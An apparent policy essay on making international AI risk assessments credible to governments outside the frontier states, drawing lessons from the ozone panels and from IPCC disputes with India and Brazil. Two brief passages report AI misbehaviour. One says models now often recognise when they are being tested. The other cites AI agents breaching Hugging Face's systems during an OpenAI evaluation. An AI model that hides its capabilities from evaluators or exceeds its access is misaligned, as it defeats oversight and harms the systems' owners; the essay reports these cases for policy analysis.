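# Making international AI risk assessments credible to governments outside the frontier states

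## What these assessments are and what makes a government believe one

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing research that experts write to inform governments' decisions. It has a known issuing authority, known participants and a public result, which distinguishes it from the private advice a scientist might give a minister. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash's opening chapter of a 2006 book, uses roughly these criteria. The term covers the process as well as the report, including choosing the authors, answering the reviewers and agreeing on a summary.

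Governments have relied on assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate since at least the 1980s, and since 2023 they have sponsored assessments of artificial intelligence (AI). The sources for AI assessments are unusually narrow, because most of the evidence and much of the expertise come from the frontier states. These are the states whose companies build the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China. Almost all other governments lack a leading developer at home to question. Their citizens and agencies use foreign models, and they may employ only a handful of people who could check a claim about what such a model does.

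Experience with AI is uneven too. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate was probably below 10%. Officials in those regions have to make rules based largely on other people's experience. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced its first report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI can displace workers and widen inequality in places that lack institutions, skills and data. A government in this position may question an assessment's facts, authors, framing or consequences without denying that AI carries risks.

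### Four assessment bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known assessment body. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as lead authors, others contribute on narrow subjects, and thousands more comment on the drafts (IPCC 2024). According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, governments agree on the scope, elect the scientific leaders, nominate authors, review the results and approve the short summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle of reports takes six to seven years. The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023.

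The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has three expert panels, which cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and the technology and economics of substitutes. The treaty's parties set them up in 1989 under an article that obliges the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years. The panels have completed nine full assessments since 1991 and will finish the tenth at the end of 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). The parties are the main readers and write the questions for each round. Between rounds they can ask the technology panel for extra work, such as reviewing a request to exempt a use of a controlled chemical. The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* require members of the technology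 panel to serve as individual experts and take no instructions from the governments that nominate them.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 people write the report. They receive comments from reviewers, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, but have full discretion over the text. The report is for policymakers but recommends no particular policy. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared in between, the second on 25 November 2025 (Australian Department of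 Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

The UN AI panel (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) is the youngest of the four. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so the two AI assessments share a leader. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's mandate is to produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, to be presented to all member states at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can also issue briefs on subjects it chooses, and no UN body reviews or approves its findings. It published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. According to that report's page, the next annual report will inform the Dialogue's second session, in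 New York in May 2027.

### What the Harvard-led project found

The Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme led from Harvard for several years around 2000, studied whether assessments of this kind change anything. Its members compared assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity, water and other subjects to find out why some mattered and others did not. Many had little visible effect, while others influenced audiences that had been much less receptive at the outset. National officials often ignored new information when they had already committed themselves to a goal, when the issue seemed too minor to deserve their attention, or when they believed that other governments would respond only to power.

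The researchers first counted an assessment as influential only if it led governments or others to adopt policies that they would not have adopted otherwise. They dropped this strict test because it would miss most effects, which can take many years and reach policy indirectly. They also looked for changes in who takes part in an issue, what the participants want and believe, which institutions connect them and in what terms they argue. In the 2006 book, Susanne Moser's study of Maine and Hawai‘i found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed, to differing degrees, to slow changes in how both states dealt with the issue. Similarly, an assessment of AI-assisted fraud would fail the strict test if a ministry read it and passed no law, even if the ministry appointed an official to follow the subject and brought the central bank into the discussion.

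Halfway through, the team also changed its mind about where influence comes from, having expected to find it in the contents of the reports and in the ties between authors and officials. Clark and colleagues write that in almost every case the influence came from the longer process in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and learned from each other, rather than from the report itself. Liliana Andonova's chapter on Poland and Bulgaria supports this. The two countries responded differently to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned, and Andonova traces the difference to how the assessors worked, from data collection to the final report.

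The other change was that credibility, which the researchers had expected to be the important quality, turned out to be one of three. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues identified them as salience, credibility and legitimacy in *Information as Influence*, a 2002 working paper, and the 2006 book builds on these three.

**Salience** is a government's belief that the information bears on its own decisions. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls open models and fair access to computing power and data essential. Vaishnaw welcomes the report,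 but a ministry that shares those priorities and has few frontier systems in use may find that much of the text has little bearing on its decisions.

**Credibility** is the belief that the information is scientifically sound. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. This matters to a ministry that buys foreign models and has only the developer's test results to go on. The ministry will find Bengio and colleagues' claim credible if it thinks the data are reliable, the conclusion follows from them, and independent reviewers have looked for other explanations.

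**Legitimacy** is the belief that the process was fair and considered the concerns of those it affects. The *International AI Safety Report* is more open to challenge on this point. According to the UK Government's page on the report's advisory panel, the panel's national nominees come from the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit. The African countries on the 2026 list are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A ministry in Ghana, which is not on the list, could accept every finding and still ask why a process that the British government commissioned and staffed should decide which AI risks deserve the world's attention.

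All three are judgments that readers make, so they differ from one reader to the next. Calling an assessment credible or legitimate makes little sense without saying to whom. The same text may satisfy Canada's government but not Ghana's.

Clark and colleagues also propose that an assessment must reach a minimum threshold on each of the three attributes, so excellent science cannot compensate for a process that a government thinks unfair. A government that finds a report sound but irrelevant will put it aside, and more peer review will not change that. People designing an assessment should therefore work next on whichever attribute the government in question considers weakest, though scientists are seldom inclined to do so when that attribute is legitimacy. The 2006 chapter calls the thresholds a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition, and a report can pass all three and still change nothing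 if the finance ministry has other plans.

### Judging by proxy

The ministries described above cannot rerun the experiments behind an assessment, and usually cannot judge the methods either. Clark and colleagues consider this normal for officials facing a complex problem, and they cite a long line of research on how people with little time decide by rules of thumb. A government therefore judges an assessment by features it can evaluate instead of the claims it can't, and the easiest feature to use is who wrote it.

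The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduces the report to Australian readers on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026. Before giving any findings, the page names Australia's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and four Australian organisations that contributed. This suggests the department thought readers would first want to know about Australia's involvement, though one page from a friendly government is weak evidence of how officials reach their views. The report's organisers also rely on local ties, since they expect the national nominees to promote the findings at home.

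Specialists also use proxies, such as independence, to judge assessments. A week after the UN AI panel's preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded with *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They set aside the report's contents to examine how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence, which they considered more fundamental. As researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden, they could have assessed the science directly.

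Governments also have an older reason to ask who wrote an assessment. One school of international relations holds that states compete for power, so a government should presume that information from abroad is an attempt to manipulate it. On that view, a global assessment is another way for strong countries to steer weak ones. Clark and colleagues observe, however, that governments become more open to outside expertise, and look for experts with connections to scientists elsewhere, when a problem is complex and their own welfare depends on what other governments do. On AI, most ministries outside the frontier states have reason for both suspicion and openness, because they need to know what the leading developers are doing and nearly everyone who can tell them has some tie to a frontier state.

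Proxies can lead a government to trust an assessment too much or too little. An author's nationality is little help in judging whether a claim is true. Having a compatriot on an advisory panel doesn't prove that the country's concerns shaped the text either. The nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. But a ministry without specialists has few better options, so it is reasonable to ask who took part, who paid and who had final say over the text.

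### When raising one attribute lowers another

Clark and colleagues observed that procedures meant to strengthen one of the three attributes often weakened another. Their main example is the choice of authors. Organizers can recruit the best scientists and keep them away from politics, or they can include people with less expertise whom the relevant governments trust. Recruiting on reputation alone makes an assessment more credible to other scientists, but it tends to draw authors from a few rich countries. If organizers recruit for trust, the assessment gains legitimacy, but critics can say that nationality was put ahead of competence. The conflict is mildest where good scientists from many countries are available, but in frontier AI they are scarce.

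Employees of the leading AI developers know things about the newest models that outsiders do not, but their employers have an interest in the conclusions. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed that the UN AI panel should be independent of large technology firms, yet four of its 40 members hold their main posts at American ones. Oweke therefore doubts that the panel can be independent of them. Removing the four would answer a doubtful ministry's first objection, but the panel would lose some knowledge of how the companies build and test their systems.

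Oweke also argues that too much government involvement damages an assessment's scientific standing, while complete isolation from governments makes it irrelevant to those who should use it. Oweke's "political legitimacy" is broader than Clark's term because it includes responsiveness to governments' priorities, which Clark would count as salience. When states negotiated the UN AI panel, the developing countries' bloc asked for a limited channel through which governments could guide its administration, and for more say over nominations. The richer countries opposed any opening for government influence. Oweke negotiated for that bloc and is not a neutral source, but the disagreement is what the framework would predict. States that feel well represented among the experts have little need for a further channel and can concern themselves mainly with credibility.

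Publishing quickly makes an assessment more salient but can make it less credible. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Carina Prunkl explain that they began issuing updates because a single yearly report could not keep pace with the field. The UN AI panel has gone further. In September 2026 it released an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, on AI agents that breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while under evaluation at OpenAI. The brief was timely because the incident had happened that summer and world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke points out, though, that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, whereas the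 IPCC's long cycle leaves room for extensive review. The "unedited" label may give a government that already distrusts the panel another reason to doubt the brief.

### How far the framework can be trusted

Clark and colleagues say that they chose cases to broaden understanding and explore propositions, leaving hypothesis tests to later scholars. Several of the cases are regional studies that do not meet the group's own definition of a global assessment. Hypothesis tests were still rare about ten years later. According to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, a summary of a study by Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts on how knowledge about ecosystems affects policy, earlier work on science and policy had been qualitative or had concentrated on a few cases.

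The lack of measurement especially weakens the idea of thresholds. Nobody has established how much legitimacy is enough, and researchers usually judge whether an assessment reached the minimum after they know how it fared. When a report fails, they can generally find an attribute that fell short, and if they can't, the failure still doesn't contradict the framework, because reaching the minimum was never supposed to guarantee success. The framework is therefore more useful for listing the ways an assessment can fail with a particular government than for predicting whether it will succeed.

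Interests are the larger problem. A government may accept an assessment because it already wanted the policy, or attack the authors because it objects to the cost. The project's cases show how hard it is to separate an assessment's credibility from these interests. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mostly because the political setting changed. Wendy Torrance, asking why a 1985 assessment from a meeting at Villach in Austria transformed the climate debate when earlier ones had failed, had to credit political context as well as content. Skeptics in international relations expect scientific information to have the least independent effect on issues that involve security and economic advantage. AI involves both, so fair procedures may produce less agreement on AI than they did on acid rain.

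## How the ozone panels won over doubtful governments

Many commentators treat the Montreal Protocol as proof that a scientific assessment can change governments' minds. The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry fought the idea, and governments did not begin negotiating until 1982.

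Two groups of governments resisted cutting CFCs. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union together made about two-thirds of the world's supply, and their officials questioned whether cuts were needed. India and China made and used little, and they objected to sharing the burden of a problem that rich countries had caused. In *Contrasting Approaches*, Richard Benedick (1999) recalls an Indian diplomat saying "rich man's problem -- rich man's solution". Much of the history rests on the detailed accounts of Benedick, who was the chief American negotiator and had reason to present the outcome as a success.

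### Why Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union gave way

In 1984 two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, started a joint assessment with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the German research ministry and the European Commission, among others. According to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick's testimony to the US Senate (2005), about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. The result, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. The Commission's involvement probably helped, because the European Community was the main opponent of controls and would have found a study it had co-sponsored harder to dismiss.

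The assessment gave all sides a common body of data, which Benedick considers the precondition for a deal. But it did not show that the ozone layer was thinning. Thirty years of measurements had revealed no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The limited measurements of ultraviolet radiation even showed less of it reaching the ground. It was therefore reasonable for a European official to ask for proof of harm in 1986.

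In 1985 a British team at Halley Bay in Antarctica reported an alarming drop in early-spring ozone, to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Scientists advised Benedick to keep this "ozone hole" out of the argument because nobody yet understood it, and if CFCs turned out not to be the cause, the case for strong controls would be badly weakened. Benedick also insisted that the American delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against it.

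Much of the remaining persuasion was diplomatic. Benedick says that the European Community relied on data and arguments from a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found a Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. The State Department cultivated Belgium, Denmark and Germany within the Community, sent diplomats and scientists to Japan and the Soviet Union, and began joint space research with the Soviets. At Montreal in September 1987, Japan and the Soviet Union unexpectedly joined the American side. The Community, isolated and divided, accepted a plan to halve CFC output.

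American companies had their own reasons to want a treaty. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and American producers then complained that their European rivals had gained an unfair advantage, according to Grundmann (2018) in *Ozone and climate governance*. An international limit would bind the Europeans too. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer, publicly supported a cap on the growth of emissions, which broke the industry's united front, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. DuPont had spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. Many observers suspected that it wanted a treaty to create a market for its replacements.

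The 1985 assessment narrowed the argument more than it settled it. European producers were still citing scientific uncertainty after their American competitors, who had access to the same 1,100-page report, had changed sides.

### What the Ozone Trends Panel added

Firmer evidence came after the signing. While diplomats finished their work in Montreal, researchers were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere, and about two weeks later they announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had convened with WMO, UNEP and others, published a re-analysis of all the available measurements. After adjusting for natural variation, it found small but statistically significant losses well beyond Antarctica, including over the populated regions of the northern hemisphere.

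Benedick and Grundmann disagree about how firmly the panel blamed CFCs. Benedick told the Senate that the panel's report implicated them "beyond dispute". Grundmann writes that the panel agreed that ozone was declining globally but not on the causes, and stresses that the report came too late to explain the treaty. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) supports Grundmann on the global decline, reporting that the panel concluded only that CFCs and other trace gases may well be responsible. The evidence against CFCs was stronger over Antarctica. The National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* explains that scientists there found ozone dropping at about the same latitudes where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the reaction that destroys ozone, was rising.

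The models behind the treaty had underestimated the ozone loss that instruments measured. Governments that had settled for halving CFCs now had reason to go further, and Britain's position changed the most. In 1985 the British government, then strongly opposed to controls, had stopped funding the Antarctic mission that discovered the hole, and the American chemical manufacturers' association replaced the money. In June 1990 Margaret Thatcher told the second meeting of the treaty's parties, in London, that the scientific evidence was growing, and called for higher targets and shorter deadlines, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

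Britain's change of position followed the evidence more closely than any other doubtful government's. But ICI, Britain's main CFC producer, had meanwhile decided to move quickly into chlorine-free substitutes, and Falkner reports that it tried to convince the British government that an early switch was feasible. By 1990 the science and ICI's interests favoured the same policy, so Britain's case can't show that science alone would have been enough.

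Scholars divide the credit in several ways. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of it to an "epistemic community", a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Benedick as a member, so his account and Haas's are not fully independent.

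Karen Litfin's 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* emphasises how people framed the evidence. *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on the India Environment Portal, summarises Litfin as arguing that scientists' power to persuade depends on the strength of rival ways of describing the problem rather than on the posts they hold. The phrase "ozone hole" fits this argument well. Grundmann notes that people had earlier pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, and that the image of a hole made the same subject urgent.

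According to Parson's (1997) summary in *International Environmental Negotiations*, a study of the talks by Szell, a former negotiator, found that bargaining itself favoured tighter controls. This explanation does not depend on networks or framing. Advocates could open with extreme demands, retreat, and still end up with stricter rules than before. The most their opponents could ask for was the status quo, and even defending that in public could harm them.

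Commercial interests and American pressure explain most of the 1987 compromise, since nobody had yet measured a global loss. The measurements of 1987 and 1988 do more to explain why governments kept tightening the treaty afterward.

### What India and China wanted

None of this met the objections of India or China. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to accept its obligations. Some populous developing countries had proposed limits per person, which would have left them room to grow. The other negotiators firmly refused, and India and China stayed outside the treaty.

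The newly industrialising countries outside the treaty were in a strong position at the London meeting. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, told the meeting that the existing parties accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption. But two of the countries outside the treaty held over a third of the world's people, and if they built refrigerators with CFCs, their growth would eventually outweigh the cuts made elsewhere. Tolba said that such countries needed incentives to skip CFCs altogether, and that there could be no meaningful treaty without agreement on those incentives.

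According to UNEP's record of the meeting, one delegate from a developing country complained of having to turn investors away because of the national CFC quota. Another pointed out that rich countries wrote laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. Several called for fairly priced substitutes. But delegates generally agreed that recent data left no doubt about the danger to the ozone layer, though some wanted more research.

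The parties changed the treaty's terms in three days. Industrialised countries agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, with developing countries to follow about ten years later. The parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Its first executive committee had seven developing countries and seven others, with Finland as chair and Mexico as vice-chair.

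They also added wording to the preamble about developing countries' development needs and about giving them additional money and access to technology. Delegates from several rich countries accepted responsibility under the "polluter pays" principle, though one major prospective contributor insisted that the arrangement set no precedent.

After the parties adopted the changes by consensus in London, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She promised to recommend it to her government. China's delegate spoke of useful progress and said he would recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Grundmann contrasts the climate talks with an ozone treaty in which developing countries "did not play a role". That is wrong about London, though it may describe much of the bargaining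 before 1987.

### Did science or money persuade them?

The evidence favors money over scientific doubt as the reason India and China stayed out of the ozone treaty at first. If they had doubted the science, the findings of 1988 should have brought them in, but they waited for the London agreement. In the meeting's record, both delegates attributed their change of mind to the treaty's new terms.

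Money may not fully explain why doubtful governments joined, because the amounts were small compared with the cost of compliance. Thatcher offered at least $9 million for the fund's first three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In 1997 the Indian organisation Development Alternatives complained in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that the fund was slow and centralised. It put India's net cost of compliance at about $1.6 billion and the fund's approvals over the previous four years at some $24 million, or 1.5% of that. The comparison is harsh because the phase-out still had many years to run. India had joined for a promise of money, but the equal seats on the committee and the new wording may have mattered to it as well. No record from the time shows how much of its decision was due to the money and how much to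 the recognition.

India and China also had an economic reason to join. As Gallagher describes, the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, so staying out would have become more costly as membership grew. According to Benedick, India used its grace period to expand CFC production, hoping to supply other developing countries after the North stopped. The plan failed when its neighbours closed their markets to outdated products.

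Science still mattered to the bargain because it helped persuade rich countries to pay. They would have had little reason to finance the conversion of factories in India if they had not believed that CFCs released there would damage the ozone above Europe and North America. Evidence of a shared danger gave India and China leverage, and the fund gave them a reason to stop holding out.

### How the panels work

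American negotiators in 1987 knew that the science did not yet justify a total ban. They wanted a treaty that governments could tighten in small steps, using independent expert panels to decide when. Article 6 requires the parties to convene the panels at least a year before each review and set their membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report. Because the first review was due in 1990, UNEP started four panels in 1988, according to its *Assessment Panels*. The parties approved them in 1989 and merged the technology and economics panels after the London meeting.

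The parties' questions can be very specific. According to UNEP, after the London meeting they asked the scientists to rate the effect of each proposed substitute on ozone and warming, and to study emissions from rockets and high-altitude aircraft. They asked the technical experts for the earliest feasible phase-out dates and the costs. When negotiations stalled in later years, the parties regularly sent the disputed options back to the panels for analysis, so a government that distrusted a proposal could get an answer to its own question.

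Governments do not negotiate the wording of the ozone panels' advice, which reached them unedited and uncensored, according to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015). Government delegates to the IPCC, by contrast, approve its summaries line by line. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Parson attributes much of the first panels' effectiveness to haste. Their organisers had to move quickly in late 1988, so they chose participants and wrote reports with little political oversight. The technology panel avoided making the parties' decisions for them. The parties seldom disputed its findings, and critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

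The technology panel had a problem that the science panel did not, because the people who knew whether industry could do without CFCs worked in industry. Two American studies in 1979 used surveys and interviews of companies. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut these figures.

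Parson explains why the panel did better ten years later. Its organisers formed a separate group for each use, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams, and filled the groups mostly with engineers from companies that bought CFCs. These companies expected stricter rules and wanted help meeting them, so they sent their best people. After years of obstruction by CFC makers, negotiators mistrusted them and kept them out until 1990. The groups repeatedly found that industry could cut further and faster than anyone had assumed, and their estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

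The organisers relied partly on ground rules and professional norms to control conflicts of interest, but more on the mix of members. Each group contained experts who understood the same technology and stood to gain from different answers. Companies selling competing substitutes served alongside users who would bear the cost of moving too fast. Anyone who overstated a claim faced colleagues with the knowledge and motive to challenge it. The method failed when companies believed they could block further controls, because they took little part and the reports were weak. It also failed when a judgment could make or ruin a particular firm, because members withheld what they knew.

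In 2012 the parties also adopted terms of reference that set a goal of drawing about half the technology panel's members from developing countries and require members to disclose their interests every year. The panel's three co-chairs in 2023, none of whom came from a chemical company, were Bella Maranion of the US Environmental Protection Agency; Marta Pizano, an independent expert from Colombia; and Ashley Woodcock, a British hospital doctor (UNEP, 2023).

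### What carries over to AI

Five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and frontier AI also comes from a few companies in even fewer states. The small number of producers helped in the ozone case largely because the biggest, DuPont, came to want a treaty. DuPont already faced limits at home and could sell replacements to customers who gave up CFCs. An AI developer has no replacement to sell to a bank that gives up AI. Refrigerator factories also had to keep buying CFCs, whereas an AI developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it.

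A larger difference is that balloons and satellites can measure ozone in any country. British researchers at Halley Bay found an ozone loss that American models had not predicted. Benedick says American and Japanese satellites had not signalled the loss because their software rejected readings so far below the expected range. Doubtful governments could eventually compare independent records that agreed. Gaps in measurement remained, though, as scientists learned in 2018 when they found an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical.

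AI has no such quantity. Researchers can count fraud cases or test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but the results depend on the test and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The ozone case still suggests that it is worth funding a second set of instruments run by someone else. A ministry that distrusts American test results could learn more from a test run in Nairobi or São Paulo than from another American one.

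Substitutes made cutting CFCs affordable, but most governments outside the frontier states want more AI, so a technology panel for AI would have to compare safeguards rather than substitutes. For climate change, Parson advised starting with narrow problems that no single firm can solve. Voice-cloning fraud might be such a problem for AI. A working group could bring together banks, telephone companies, rival makers of detection software and a few AI developers, all of which know part of the problem and would gain from different remedies. It would also ease the shortage of experts from outside the frontier states, since Kenya and Brazil have no frontier developer but many people who deal with fraud every day.

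The weak point of this plan is that companies have less reason to share what they know with the UN AI panel than they had with the ozone panels. They lent engineers to those panels because binding cuts were already in place and they expected further cuts. The UN AI panel reports to an annual Dialogue, which imposes no limits.

Money would be harder to arrange as well. The London preamble called the sum needed to help developing countries "predictable", because engineers could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of what it would cost Ghana to manage the risks of AI. India's call for fair access to computing power and data is closer to its position in 1990 than to Britain's in 1986. Stronger evidence on frontier risks would not meet that request, and neither AI assessment has a fund that could.

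## Why India, Brazil and others distrusted the climate panel

India and China stayed out of the ozone treaty mainly because of its terms, and most delegates from developing countries accepted the science. On climate change, officials in India and Brazil questioned the science as well as the terms. Researchers have studied their reasons since the 1990s.

Their doubts fall into four kinds. An official may think the facts are wrong, the authors do not speak for the country, the question puts the country at a disadvantage, or the remedy will cost too much. One person can hold several of these doubts at once, and may voice one while meaning another. People who design assessments need to tell these doubts apart, because a better measurement will not satisfy someone who objects to the question.

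### Few researchers and little attention in India

Some of what looked like Indian distrust was a lack of time and money. In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, a Harvard discussion paper, Biermann (1999) found that bodies such as the IPCC had limited influence on Indian policy. Biermann gave three main reasons: global environmental problems ranked low on India's national agenda, the country had little independent capacity to research them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments.

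*Climate Change Science and Policy* (Kandlikar and Sagar, 1997) had already described the research gap in detail, partly from conversations with Indian scientists. A later version, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India* (Sagar, 1999), was based on detailed interviews. The 1997 paper came out of the same Harvard-led project that proposed the framework of salience, credibility and legitimacy, so it does not independently support that framework.

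Fewer than a hundred people in India worked continuously on climate change. The national climate research programme had about $2.5 million over five years, while the American global change programme spent $1.7 billion a year, most of it on climate. One leading monsoon modeller, who was also an IPCC lead author, had tried for five years to get a $10,000 computer and failed. He and his students used a cluster of eight workstations that served 2,500 students and 1,000 staff.

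One official in India's environment ministry handled all of the country's IPCC business, along with other matters arising from the 1992 Rio summit. The IPCC sent its requests for authors, reviewers and comments to the government. As a result, some qualified Indians never heard from the IPCC, others received drafts from several working groups at once, and replies were late.

This makes a government's silence hard to interpret. A ministry that sends no comments on a draft AI report may agree, object, or have nobody free to read 200 pages. Kandlikar and Sagar list five gaps between international assessments and India: resources, relevance, participation, perception and policy culture. Inviting more Indian authors would directly narrow only the participation gap.

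### When officials think the facts are wrong

India's clearest factual dispute was over methane, a greenhouse gas that microbes release from flooded rice fields. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that Indian rice fields emitted 37.8 million tonnes a year, more than a third of the estimated world total from rice. The agency had based its figure for India on emission rates from European and North American studies.

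In 1991 Indian scientists began taking their own measurements, with initial funding from their government. Nearly 50 researchers from 16 laboratories took readings at 17 sites. Kandlikar and Sagar report that the researchers' estimate was about 4 million tonnes a year, with a range of 3 to 6 million. The Indian scientists attributed the difference to local soils and farming practices, and to how each team had scaled up from single fields to the whole country.

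The international research community effectively ignored this result. One reason may be that many Indian scientists published in Indian journals, because their colleagues could not easily get the expensive foreign ones. Other researchers later lowered the best estimate for the world's rice fields from 100 to 60 million tonnes, which was closer to India's position, although Kandlikar and Sagar saw little sign that the estimates had settled.

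Brazil had a smaller complaint and got a better response. Biomass, such as firewood and charcoal, supplied about 30% of the country's primary energy in 1991, but an early version of the IPCC's method for calculating national emissions lacked proper coefficients for burning it. According to *A critique of the IPCC/OECD/IEA methodology for assessing the greenhouse gas emissions*, Brazilian experts pointed this out in meetings with the American agency, and the revised method listed coefficients for firewood and charcoal.

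Doubts of this kind are the easiest to answer. The people running the assessment need measurements from the country itself and a way for its experts to get corrections into the text. India had the measurements, but they hardly reached the international debate. The Brazilians met directly with people who could change the method.

### When officials do not trust the authors

IPCC leaders have long assumed that governments will accept a report more readily if their own scientists helped to write it, as Lahsen (2002) notes in *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*. Lahsen, an anthropologist, began fieldwork among Brazilian scientists, officials and activists in 1999. She later found a case that contradicts the assumption, which she presents in *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South* (2009), based mostly on interviews from 2002.

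The dispute was over whether the undisturbed Amazon forest is a carbon "sink" (absorbs more carbon than it releases). NASA, the European Union and Brazil were funding a large experiment that measured carbon dioxide from towers above the trees. European scientists and their Brazilian colleagues found sinks as large as six tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. American scientists, who worked mainly at one site, found that the forest was roughly in balance or releasing carbon. They warned that the towers missed much of the gas that escapes on windless nights.

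The IPCC's 2000 report on land use favoured the idea of a large carbon sink and left out caveats about the highest figure. Carlos Nobre, who directed Brazil's federal centre for climate research, publicly supported the idea of a sink, as did most of the Brazilian newspaper articles that Lahsen collected. Brazilian officials still did not accept it, which suggests that national participation is not enough to produce trust.

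Officials in the foreign and science ministries, who set Brazil's position in climate talks, distrusted the climate panel. One called the evidence "junk science". Several told Lahsen that foreign training, foreign research money and ties to campaign groups prevented Brazilian scientists from recognising the national interest. One said that a scientist without a domestic way of thinking was "like a parrot", repeating what developed countries taught. Still, Brazilian policymakers generally ranked their leading climate experts with the best abroad, and they wanted Brazilians to take part in the IPCC.

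Brazil's negotiating position explains much of the hostility. Deforestation caused about three-quarters of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and its diplomats tried to keep the subject out of the talks. Cutting down a forest looks worse if the forest is absorbing other countries' carbon. One official complained that "you are going to be accused that you are destroying the sink". Nobre and other scientists wanted foreign payments for preserving the forest. The foreign and science ministries opposed the payments, but the environment ministry supported them, and some of its officials accepted the evidence for a sink.

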